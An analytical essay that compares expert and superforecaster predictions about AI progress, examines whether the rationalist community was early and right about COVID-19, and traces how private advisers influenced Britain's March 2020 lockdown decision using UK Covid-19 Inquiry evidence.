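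In the ninth survey, which closed on 10 June, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A minister who wanted to know whether governments would intervene would probably have counted it.

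Other forecasts will take decades to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the public gave 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in the tenth survey associated rapid AI progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

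### Disagreement in November 2026

The panel made its spring forecasts before AI's largest mathematical results, which changed some people's minds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

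Patel argues that AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. This limits AI in mathematics, because mathematicians also want new concepts and theories. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. The persistence and wide reading that helped AI solve old conjectures should therefore be even more useful in AI research. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because its staff were using AI.

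The disputed step is the one from faster research to superintelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss whether AI could keep improving itself without more computing power or new real-world data, with each better model using the same chips more efficiently to design the next. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that the gains would continue for long. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process, most likely in 2027, and thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

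| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; median year 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 80% by 2100; median year 2047 if it happens |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median year 2040 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
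| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Same | More than 50% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

Some of this disagreement is about definitions and when the forecasts were made. A system could meet LEAP's standard by outperforming 90% of professionals without matching the best expert in any field. The panellists might also give earlier dates if asked again after the autumn. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who were discussing the same event, agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge. Both thought society needs a plan for that event. A government that waited for them to agree on the odds would have little time left if Kokotajlo were right.

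The next few years will test Kokotajlo's forecast more than Erdil's. Kokotajlo thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by 2029, so he will have been wrong if it hasn't. Erdil gave it a 20% chance, which would be a defensible forecast whether or not it arrives by then.

### Whether AI forecasters count as independent

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much AI forecasters' errors overlap, which is needed to calculate how many independent opinions a panel like LEAP effectively contains. Indirect evidence suggests the overlap is large.

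Forecasters use many of the same sources. LEAP's survey includes a question about METR's time measure, and Patel also uses METR's research to argue for a short timeline. If that measure exaggerates progress on real work, it will mislead many people in the same direction. Several of Patel's other figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in how fast people think the companies are moving.

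Some forecasters also help one another directly. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen for working on significant parts of the November essay. Larsen and Kokotajlo had earlier co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The essay and *AI 2027* are therefore not independent opinions, though that doesn't make Patel's argument wrong.

The answers of LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also converged. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Both groups may have learned from the same real progress, or the superforecasters may have moved towards the experts after reading the panel's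 published results. The averages can't show which happened, and the closer agreement is stronger evidence of AI's importance only if it came from learning about real progress.

As more questions are resolved, the institute could measure the overlap by checking whether panellists who get a question wrong tend to err in the same direction. It would need questions on many subjects. Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, so the forecasters' errors were at least partly independent. But on the four AI questions, superforecasters and specialists both underestimated the probability of what happened, so averaging the two groups would not have corrected the error.

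## Whether the rationalist community was early and right about COVID-19

Many of the people who expect AI to advance quickly and dangerously belong to the rationalist community or read its blogs. A common argument for listening to them is that rationalists were early and right about COVID-19. While the outbreak was still growing, the blogger Jacob Falkovich wrote in *Seeing the Smoke* (2020) that the virus was the best test since Bitcoin of whether rationalists could do much better than common sense. He offered his warning "for reality to grade".

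A year later, the science writer Tom Chivers drew a lesson about AI from the rationalists' response to COVID-19. In UnHerd's *Can Dominic Cummings read the room?* (2021), he recalled that he had often gone along with the elite consensus of March 2020, which was wrong about masks, while rationalists had been quicker to see the danger. He suggested that people might take the rationalists' fears about AI "a bit more seriously too", and disclosed that he had written a book on the subject.

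The smoke image comes from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% went to investigate, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to LessWrong, had used the image to explain why people don't act on the dangers of AI, and Falkovich borrowed it to write about the virus.

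### What members posted, and when

LessWrong is public, so anyone can check the dates of its posts. In *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a member counted the site's posts about the virus and, with readers' help, found only six up to 20 February 2020. They covered stockpiling, hand-washing, lasting disability among survivors, a request for forecasters, how to read the case counts, and the risk of a global disaster. By that date, WHO had declared an emergency and hundreds of people on the Diamond Princess had caught the virus.

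The disaster warning was the clearest of the six, and it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, not LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members are also rationalists. In *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak*, on 26 January, Matthew Barnett gave a chance of more than 2% that the outbreak would kill over 50 million people within a year. A 2% chance of 50 million deaths is equivalent, on average, to 1 million deaths. The recorded toll a year later was about 2 million, so the disaster he described did not happen, though one outcome can't show whether his estimate of the probability was right.

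Members posted almost daily from 20 February, and four or five times a day after 27 February. Falkovich published his warning on his blog on the 27th, and a copy went up on LessWrong the next day. He advised readers to learn the symptoms, stock up on food, soap and medicine, and decide in advance what would make them change their routines. He gave little new evidence because he was writing for people who were already uneasy but didn't want to look foolish.

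Other members were still hesitant to act that week. On 25 February, they discussed when to cancel an in-person workshop. The most popular answer was to wait until the virus was definitely spreading in the United States and officials had begun announcing measures such as school closures.

### Earlier than whom?

In December 2025, a critic compared these dates with what others were doing at the time and concluded that the community's early warning was a myth. The comparisons below count from 27 February, when posting took off.

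| Event in 2020 | Date | Compared with 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 37% of Americans tell pollsters they are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US | 24–26 January | About a month earlier |
| The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic | 2 February | 25 days earlier |
| US share prices start to fall sharply | 20 or 24 February | 7 or 3 days earlier |
| The CDC warns Americans that disruption to daily life may be severe | 25 February | 2 days earlier |
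| Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medicine | 26 February | 1 day earlier |
| WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 11 March | 13 days later |
| The UK government advises people to avoid non-essential contact | 16 March | 18 days later |

If one counts from Barnett's warning instead, the community was a week ahead of the report in The New York Times and two days ahead of Carter Mecher's "this is going to be bad" on the Red Dawn chain. But one person's post doesn't show what most members believed.

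Defenders point out that the evidence was easy to miss. The New York Times ran about 85 articles on the virus in the first week of February, and a reader would have had to pick out the one about a pandemic. The poll is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people reported surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika too. Some rationalists were already buying supplies and cancelling large gatherings in early February, which takes more effort than telling a pollster that you are very concerned. They were not the only people preparing, though, as shoppers had emptied some New York stores of face masks in January.

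Much of this preparation was private. One member who started early said he had treated it as a list of chores and had seen no need to announce conclusions that anyone could draw from public data. Others were working out how their shared houses would isolate. These accounts are plausible, but they share the weakness of other recollections of January 2020. Other groups also prepared privately. The member who counted the posts also doubted that private preparation could explain such a sudden jump on 27 February. He thought most members, himself included, had been waiting for someone else to raise the alarm, much like the people in the smoky room.

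A few members bet on their beliefs. Wei Dai reported a gain of about 700% on options that paid out if share prices fell. Another member missed Dai's comments but sold at about the same time and made about 3%. A third gave up because his bank wanted him to phone first. Dai's profit is impressive, but people who lose money on such bets seldom post about it, so these reports may not be representative.

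Rationalists are best compared with people of similar education, work and location who had never read LessWrong. The general public followed the news less closely and had less mathematical training, and it would be unfair to expect amateurs to match disease specialists. Technology workers may have been early whether or not they were rationalists. People in Silicon Valley were already worried by 13 February, when Vox published a story mocking them for it. Nobody surveyed rationalists and a matched group at the time, so the size of any lead is unknown, but the dates suggest that members who followed the forum closely were ahead of many employers and officials. An emergency department worker in Australia found that posts on LessWrong predicted his hospital managers' policy changes two or three days in advance.

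Rationalists sometimes treated official agencies and experts as the same thing. In March 2020, Aaronson, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, rejected a popular article's advice to listen only to authoritative sources such as the CDC, and argued that the previous two months had taught the opposite lesson. He had a point about the agencies, but anyone who listened to specialists could have been just as worried a month before Falkovich's post. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had published an estimate on 25 January that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others.

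### Whether the advice was right

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher who was active in effective altruism, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in April 2020 that the movement's members had recognised the threat before most non-experts did. But he said that much of their discussion since then had been overconfident and so irritating that specialists were leaving it.

Lewis's main example was that members kept rediscovering textbook material, such as how to estimate a death rate during an outbreak. Suppose doctors have confirmed 1,000 cases, of whom 10 have died, 490 have recovered and 500 are still ill. Dividing deaths by cases gives 1%. But if those still ill die at the same rate as the others did, there will be 20 deaths, or 2%. If another 3,000 people were infected but felt well and never took a test, the rate among everyone infected is 0.5%. Falkovich used a death rate of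 2% in February, and his readers argued in the comments about both corrections. They were asking the right questions, but they would have saved time by consulting an epidemiology textbook.

Lewis also objected to how members criticised the British government for trying to slow the virus instead of suppressing it. He thought SAGE's papers were weeks ahead of the critics in the issues they covered, and that the critics who turned out to be right were right by luck. That is a little harsh, because although SAGE's scientists had considered more, the critics' simple argument that hospitals would run out of beds was correct and important.

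Masks are the community's best example of good advice. On 23 March, Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence on his blog and concluded that masks probably helped, 11 days before the CDC recommended cloth ones to the public. He thought the CDC had confused a lack of proof with proof that masks didn't work. Lewis narrowly favoured medical masks for the public but worried that damp, dirty cloth ones might do harm. He cited a trial in which health workers with cloth masks caught more infections than a control group, but many of the controls wore medical masks, so the trial couldn't show whether cloth was worse than nothing. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting surgical masks modestly reduced infections, while the result for cloth was unclear.

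Alexander was probably right about masks in general, and Lewis had reason to be unsure about cloth. People outside the community also supported masks early. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued for them in the mainstream press before the CDC changed its advice, and Czechs took up home-made masks within a week or two after a campaign led by a writer with no connection to LessWrong.

David Manheim, a rationalist who had studied influenza pandemics for his doctorate, published an unusually full list of his mistakes in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem*. He had been slow to recognise the threat, dismissive of masks, and confident that the virus spread mainly by touch. His training and contacts made him slower than many amateurs on the same forum, because he assumed that senior CDC staff would carry out the pandemic plans he had discussed with them a few years earlier, and he relied on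 other epidemiologists and on superforecasters, who were too optimistic.

Manheim stood by some of his criticisms of other rationalists. In March, some had proposed disinfecting closed rooms with bleach and ozone, which can damage the lungs. Others had stockpiled respirators when hospitals were running out, which he considered selfish. He had also asked LessWrong's administrators to take down a post attacking the CDC because he thought it could lead to deaths, and he later apologised.

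Other members distrusted officials too much. Jan Kulveit, who led a group of rationalists and researchers that modelled the epidemic, recalled that people dismissed everything from America's drug regulator, including research summaries that were often good. He also thought the community was slow to relax. Some members still avoided fairly safe outdoor activities in 2021, after being fully vaccinated.

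One small test measured members' accuracy. In April 2020, Alexander made 20 forecasts, mostly about the pandemic, and two other LessWrong writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and a user called Bucky, answered the same questions. Alexander scored them in *Mantic Monday* with a logarithmic rule that gives zero for saying 50% every time and about 14 for a perfect set. Alexander and Bucky scored below zero and Mowshowitz just above it. Under this rule, a 90% forecast earns 0.59 points if it is right and loses 1.61 if it is wrong, so one wrong forecast at 90% cancels nearly three right ones. All three writers were about 90% sure that lockdowns would end by November. Twenty questions are too few to rank anyone reliably, and nobody outside the community answered them, but the scores don't suggest unusual foresight.

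In *Changing British Minds* (2021), Falkovich was equally frank about his later record. He had spent much of March reading about hydroxychloroquine, which turned out not to work. In December he correctly expected a new variant to cause a surge, but he underestimated the vaccines, and an options trade based on his post lost all the money put into it.

### Acting on a small chance

Alexander offered a different defence of the community in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He argued that almost nobody had predicted the pandemic, including the superforecasters and stock market investors, who had pushed prices to a record high on 12 February. He gave himself a B-minus because he had begun preparing half-heartedly in mid-February but had never publicly predicted a disaster. In his view, the people who did well had given the pandemic the same probability as experts had but reacted to it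 more sensibly.

Falkovich's model was the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he knew through LessWrong. On 6 February, Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but could, and advised readers to buy essential supplies. Her advice was right even though her prediction was wrong. Falkovich put the price of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, the supplies are worth buying if they would save a household more than $1,000 worth of trouble in one, and people can still eat the food if there is no emergency.

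Alexander had seen the same habit in a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. LessWrong's regular users, many of whom had signed up, put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15%. The regular users were no more optimistic, but they were more willing to act on a small chance. It is still unknown whether that was wise.

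This is a good argument for storing extra food, but a weaker one for closing a country's schools, where a false alarm does much more harm. It also makes it hard to judge the people who give warnings. In 2014, Tufekci gave a similar warning about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failure, because she said only that the outbreak might become a disaster, and the warning may have helped prevent one. By that standard, neither outcome could have counted against her. Readers can judge such a warning only by adding up the harm from all the false alarms, as with the hypothetical network that warned about every one of 100 outbreaks.

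The microCOVID calculator let anyone do this kind of reasoning. A group of rationalists began building it for their own use in May 2020 and released it to the public that August. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. If one person in 200 is infectious, and an hour's conversation indoors with an infectious person has a 10% chance of passing the virus on, then an hour with someone chosen at random carries a risk of 1/200 × 10%, or 500 microCOVIDs. If meeting outdoors makes infection 20 times less likely, the risk falls to 25. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of infection a year can take on 10,000 microCOVIDs in that time.

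The calculator helped people relax as well as take precautions. One user used it to persuade his father that seeing friends outdoors was safe. But the calculator came out six months after the alarm, and other public risk calculators had appeared by May. It is therefore evidence that members could explain risk clearly, not that they had foreseen the pandemic.

### What Cummings's praise is evidence of

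The community's most famous reader was Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser when the pandemic began. *Monastery and Throne*, by Falkovich and Speyer, quotes a March 2021 tweet in which Cummings wrote that Falkovich's post, which took four hours to write, and one by Alexander on 2 March 2020 had helped him and others in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong". If so, the two blog posts affected a country of 67 million people.

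Critics reply that this shows the bloggers had access to officials, not that they were accurate. Cummings already read these blogs. He probably didn't read forums for people who stockpile supplies, so those forums could not have received the same credit, even though their members had been worried at least as early. Defenders answer that the posts must have told senior officials something that wasn't yet obvious to them. That is fair, but it is mostly a criticism of the officials, who could have learned the same thing from the CDC two days before Falkovich's post.

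The posts contained little that a government could use. Alexander opened *Coronavirus* (2020) by rating his confidence as very weak and asking readers not to let the post override advice from government agencies. Falkovich later admitted that his only policy idea in February had been to shut everything down and take time to think. In 2021 he still wasn't sure whether the British lockdown had been right.

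UnHerd dates Cummings's push for a faster lockdown to 18 March, which was 20 days after Falkovich's post, not "a few days" as UnHerd says. During those 20 days, Italy locked down and Cummings heard from many other advisers.

### From COVID-19 to AI

Even a clear success with one pandemic would be only modest evidence of a group's good judgment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group reasons unusually well. If such groups raise the alarm early 60% of the time, and ordinary groups of keen news readers do so 40% of the time, one early alarm raises that chance only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the increase stays small as long as many ordinary people were worried too.

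Warnings about AI are also harder to check. Events showed within weeks who had been right about the virus, but a warning that AI will escape human control may go unresolved for decades. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how much they worried about extinction. Being right about the virus is probably an even poorer guide to whose fears about AI are justified.

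The community's record on AI is better evidence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and publicly criticising its focus on AI, which he now regrets. Several people he met there went on to do influential work at AI companies and safety organisations. He also cites a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely total at $650–700 billion. He also cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two other forecasters from this circle, who were close on most of their questions about 2025 but greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

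This evidence has some of the same weaknesses. Matthews works for a foundation that funds AI safety research, and he naturally remembers the people who became prominent, not those at the conference whose bets failed. Predicting that AI would become powerful is also different from predicting that it would be dangerous, and the people he met in 2015 disagreed about the dangers then and still do.

The community's records on COVID-19 and AI are good reason to hear out its warnings before they become respectable, since its members were willing to act while many others still worried about looking silly. But those records don't justify adopting its members' probabilities without checking them. Matthews takes a similar position: he still doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert any time soon, but he intends to listen if someone makes the case for it.

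## How private advisers influenced the British government in March 2020

The blog posts that Dominic Cummings read were a small part of the private advice that reached Downing Street in March 2020. He also consulted a Cambridge mathematician, the head of an AI company and two brothers who worked with data. All of them wanted the government to act faster than it planned. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published many of their emails and witness statements, so anyone can follow the exchanges almost day by day. The dated emails and photographs are better evidence than the statements, which the witnesses wrote more than two years after the events, when several had reputations to defend.

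### What SAGE advised, and why

SAGE gives ministers one agreed scientific view, which they and their officials use to make policy. In early March 2020, its advice reached ministers through COBR, the government's emergency committee, and through Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty in person. Specialist groups, including one for modelling and one for behaviour, supplied much of the evidence. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, described its links with the behaviour group as "non-existent initially" (Hallett, 2025, *Core decision-making and political governance*). This gap was serious because the effect of any restriction depended on how long people would obey it.

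On 13 March, SAGE's members unanimously agreed that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). They reasoned that an epidemic stops growing without restrictions only when enough people are immune, which is called herd immunity. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, about 60% of people need to be immune. A country that suppresses the virus in spring leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so the virus spreads again when restrictions end, perhaps in winter, when hospitals are already busy. Officials therefore planned to mitigate the epidemic so that it would have one lower, longer peak. The New Statesman explains that SAGE saw the need for immunity as an unfortunate fact, not a policy goal, and would have preferred it to come from a vaccine.

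The prediction of a second peak was correct for Britain, which had a deadlier second wave that winter. SAGE's members also thought a second peak was nearly certain in China, where the largest wave came almost three years later, after most people had been able to get a vaccine. But a second peak didn't make a single peak the better choice, because someone who avoided infection in April 2020 might get a vaccine, or at least better treatment, before the next wave. Officials assumed that no vaccine would arrive that year, but Britain began vaccinating on 8 December.

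The plan also implied a huge number of deaths. In SAGE's worst case, 80% of people would catch the virus and 1% of those would die, which is about 536,000 deaths in a population of 67 million. A COBR chart showed around 250,000 deaths if the government protected older people and asked sick people and their households to stay at home. Neither figure included deaths caused by hospitals running out of beds.

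Poor data made the danger look more distant than it was. Figures reached the modellers five to seven days late. If cases double every three days, a six-day delay makes an epidemic look a quarter of its true size. Officials also disagreed about when the epidemic would peak. COBR's charts showed a peak in June, while the health service's showed one in mid-April. Hospital deaths in England peaked on 8 April.

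### The Warner brothers' warnings

Ben Warner, a physicist and data scientist, joined Downing Street in December 2019 at Cummings's suggestion. On 12 February, as he left a pandemic exercise with Vallance, he suggested attending SAGE himself, and he went to his first meeting the next day. His brother Marc, the chief executive of Faculty AI, was working on hospital data under a contract with the National Health Service (NHS). Together, the brothers had access to the scientists' views and to data on hospital capacity.

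On 7 March, Marc Warner spoke to Vallance and then put the plan's main numbers on slides, which showed that at least 200,000 people would need a hospital bed and the NHS had about 100,000. Marc also recalls printed briefings that gave a doubling time of six or seven days when the data suggested two or three. On 8 March, Ben emailed Cummings that officials were confusing a framework for public communication with decisions about how to reduce the harm.

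Around this time, the brothers agreed that Ben should phone Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a member of SAGE. According to Marc, Ben asked him to model measures strict enough for hospitals to cope. On 10 March, Ferguson emailed Ben his existing model of the planned measures, in which deaths peaked at 4,000 to 6,000 a day. He wrote that the plan had a rational basis if the prime minister and cabinet understood and accepted this. He thought the worst outcome would be to start with mitigation, find the deaths unacceptable and change course mid-crisis.

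Ferguson was not yet calling for a lockdown. In the same email, he warned that a lockdown could be worse than the disease (Cummings, 2023, *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*). His email is public because Ben kept a printed copy. Officials have been unable to recover the emails Ben sent Ferguson in those days, and Marc had deleted his WhatsApp messages, as his clients' rules required.

At SAGE on 13 March, Ben Warner asked whether the planned measures were enough. Ferguson, Jeremy Farrar and the epidemiologist John Edmunds insisted that they were not, according to *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023). The minutes mention only a risk that the measures would not reduce demand on the NHS enough and a request for the modellers to investigate, so a minister who read them would not have known that three leading experts thought the plan inadequate. During the meeting, the behavioural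 scientist David Halpern wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper, and Ben added a blunter assessment containing an obscenity, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

That evening Ben, Cummings and an official sketched a "Plan B" on a whiteboard, which Cummings photographed at 8.09 p.m. Under this plan, the government would suppress the virus, with a full lockdown if necessary, and use the time to expand hospitals and develop tests, drugs and vaccines. Some civil servants were alarmed too. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, came in to warn them that a senior colleague had just told her there was no real plan for a pandemic.

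Ben and Cummings presented their case to Boris Johnson, the prime minister, the next day. According to Cummings, Johnson asked why Vallance, Whitty and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, weren't telling him the same thing. The question was sensible, since a few aides were telling him that most of his official advisers were wrong. Cummings replied that Vallance was changing his mind, and spoke to Vallance that afternoon. The two agreed to press together for faster action.

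### Gowers's case for acting at once

Also on 14 March, Cummings emailed Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He asked Gowers to listen to SAGE's modellers and challenge them, and said the government had perhaps two weeks to decide. Gowers sent back a short paper arguing for immediate extreme measures. He wrote that a two-week delay would multiply the harm "by a factor of 10-ish".

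If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). If they double every four days, a two-week delay multiplies them by 2^3.5, or about 11.

| Doubling time | One week's delay multiplies cases by | Two weeks' delay multiplies cases by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | 25 |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 11 |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 7 |
| 6 days | 2.2 | 5 |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 4 |

Anyone who relied on the briefings Marc Warner remembers would have expected cases to multiply by four or five during a two-week delay. If cases were doubling every three days, they would multiply by 25 in that time.

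Waiting also makes the lockdown longer. If cases double every four days before a lockdown and halve every ten days during it, a two-week delay adds three and a half doublings, each of which takes ten days of lockdown to reverse. A government that waited two weeks to protect the economy would have to keep it closed for five extra weeks. Gowers (2023) therefore thought it obviously wrong to wait until the NHS was only just able to cope, a view he says was common at the time. He saw no reason to delay a lockdown if the government was going to need one anyway.

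The best argument for waiting was that people might tire of strict rules after a few weeks, so the government should save them for the peak. Officials told Downing Street that this idea of "fatigue" came from SAGE's behavioural scientists, but Cummings says that some of those scientists later denied it. Hallett found a lack of accountability for the advice. Gowers attended a SAGE meeting and heard no calculation showing that delay was better. He suggested that Cummings ask the scientists for one, and ask whether it accounted for when the measures would have to end.

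Gowers assumed in his multiplication that cases would keep growing at the same rate during the delay. By mid-March many people were already staying at home, so waiting probably did less harm than the table suggests. His argument also doesn't show how strict a lockdown should be or what should follow it. He acknowledged in 2023 that the virus had behaved in some unexpected ways and that he couldn't be certain he was right.

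Cummings wrote back on 15 March that he basically agreed, but said official advice was that isolating vulnerable people immediately would kill more of them than it saved. Gowers couldn't see how that could be true and asked for details. A day later Cummings replied that the question was no longer relevant because the government was about to announce new measures. The published emails contain no further explanation of the claim.

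### SAGE's meeting of 18 March

Four days after that first email, Gowers joined a SAGE meeting by phone. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, attended in person. Cummings says he asked Hassabis to come, while Hassabis says in *Rule 9 Request to Dr Demis Hassabis* (2023) that Vallance invited him. Both may be true. Hassabis urged SAGE to learn from countries further into the epidemic, such as Italy and South Korea, and argued for acting early and decisively. Cummings had sent him some of SAGE's papers, and Hassabis was surprised to find no international comparisons in them.

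Gowers hardly spoke, though he briefly supported what Hassabis had said. He felt unwelcome and suspected that SAGE's members disliked having outsiders there who knew less about the relevant sciences, but he says he may have been wrong. He thinks his presence probably made little difference.

SAGE recommended closing schools across the country as soon as practicable, and the government announced the closures that day. On other restrictions, it advised that "if the interventions are required, it would be better to act early", according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). It also expected the measures announced on 16 March to have a significant effect if people complied. Cummings texted Johnson from the meeting that London needed a lockdown as soon as possible or its hospitals would collapse in 15 days. He says he left out the caveats. His timeline was close to SAGE's estimate that London could run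 out of intensive care beds by early April, but SAGE's advice on further restrictions was more conditional than his text.

The Cabinet Office had already asked for advice on a London lockdown, according to *Discussion on London lockdown* (2020), so the outsiders were not the only reason that SAGE discussed one that day. SAGE's members still thought it reasonable to assume that cases doubled every five to seven days, an important estimate that the outsiders failed to correct. Marc Warner, who remembers seeing much faster growth in the data, attended the meeting. He says he gave no substantive advice, because he had come to find out which data the officials needed.

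### How much the outsiders changed

Gowers says that, as far as he knows, he had no direct influence on policy. He thinks he strengthened Cummings's belief in rapid action because, as someone with scientific training, he could reassure Cummings that he wasn't missing an important counterargument. The whiteboard photograph supports this account, because Cummings took it the evening before he wrote to Gowers.

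Thousands of people understand exponential growth. Gowers says Cummings chose him because they knew each other from Cummings's time at the Department for Education and because Cummings admires a certain kind of successful scientist. A person who consults acquaintances he admires is likely to hear agreement whether or not he is right.

Even so, Gowers's agreement had some value. He had at first found the official policy sensible and changed his mind before Cummings contacted him, so Cummings couldn't have been sure what he would say. Gowers also wrote out his reasoning and asked what he was missing, but he got no reply from anyone who supported the official plan. He was happy for Cummings to share the paper, but he doesn't know whether anyone else in government saw it.

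The advisers were also not independent of one another. The Warners are brothers, and they had dinner with Cummings on both 12 and 13 March. They based their case against the plan on Ferguson's model and the NHS's bed figures, both of which the government already had. Their contribution was to compare the two and see that they were incompatible.

A day later, on 15 March, Angela McLean, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser and a member of SAGE, sent SAGE a paper with a graph almost identical to the one Johnson had seen. She asked how many patients the NHS could really treat and listed lockdown as an option if the number was low. She had discussed the plan's consequences with Ben a few days earlier, so she may not have reached her view entirely independently. Still, her paper suggests that SAGE would soon have seen the problem even without Cummings's friends.

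Ferguson's position had also changed. Early on 15 March, he emailed Ben the results of modelling strict measures, which he had just discussed with Vallance, and offered to brief ministers himself. He explained that the NHS was now more certain that it was far from able to cope. Ferguson, a member of the official committee, was thus also using a private channel. Cummings says this email did not cause the change of plan because he had already made up his mind, but he accepts that Ferguson's data helped persuade others.

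The brothers' most useful contribution may have been their request to Ferguson, since Ben knew of no earlier modelling of measures strict enough to suppress the virus. Officials and scientists seem to have been waiting for each other to raise the possibility of such measures. On 18 March, Halpern complained to the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, that SAGE had never properly considered a total lockdown. Sedwill replied that SAGE hadn't advised one, and wondered whether anyone had explored it properly.

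The private advisers probably brought Britain's lockdown decision forward by a few days at most, judging by a rough comparison with other countries. Leaders who had never heard from Gowers or the Warners acted at about the same time or sooner. Spain announced a lockdown on 14 March, France's began on 17 March and Germany restricted meetings on 22 March, a day before Britain's lockdown. Even a few days could have saved many lives, since acting four days sooner halves the number of cases if they double every four days.

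Johnson took nine days after the meeting on 14 March to order a lockdown. Cummings had not asked for one immediately, because he thought Johnson would refuse and go back to the old plan. Cummings recalls that Johnson wavered on 18 and 19 March, depending on whom he had spoken to last. Private advice is vulnerable to this because the next private adviser can change the decision-maker's mind.

### What the official reports concluded

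In October 2021, two House of Commons committees reported that the close agreement between ministers and their scientists indicated "a degree of groupthink", a form of herding. The committees thought this had made Britain less open to what other countries were doing. Hassabis had noticed a similar lack of attention to other countries in SAGE's papers.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, found that the government had prepared mainly for influenza. She also found that its advisers had too little freedom to disagree and faced too little outside challenge, and that groupthink often weakened their advice.

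Hallett's second report, in November 2025, was more favourable to the scientists. She concluded that SAGE "did work well" and gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, but she criticised how it recruited its members and how the government commissioned its advice. These findings are compatible with the committees' verdict, because SAGE could answer the questions it received well and still leave out an option that nobody had asked about.

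Hallett was much harsher about Downing Street. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* reports that she found a "toxic and chaotic culture" there. She named Cummings among those whose behaviour had been destabilising. She also found that Johnson had let the loudest voices prevail, while colleagues, particularly women, often went unheard. Gowers and the Warners got a hearing because Cummings trusted them, and an official with an equally good objection but no such friend might have been ignored.

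Whitty and Collet-Fenson, making the advisers' own case in 2021, valued informal contacts abroad and defended giving ministers a single agreed scientific view. They argued that ministers can't settle disputes between epidemiologists and, without an agreed view, could simply choose the expert they liked best. But seeking agreement can obscure dissent, as it did in SAGE's minutes of 13 March. SAGE was unanimous, and correct, about a second peak, but three members' strong objection to the current plan appeared in the minutes only as a mention of risk. Informal contacts abroad also can't help a committee much if its papers leave out what members learn from them.

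### The estimated cost of delay

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of those in the first wave. By that estimate, waiting a week multiplied deaths by about 1.9 (1/0.52). Gowers's arithmetic gives a factor of 3.4 if cases double every four days. The inquiry's figure is probably lower because people had already cut their contacts after the advice of 16 March, which slowed the epidemic's growth.

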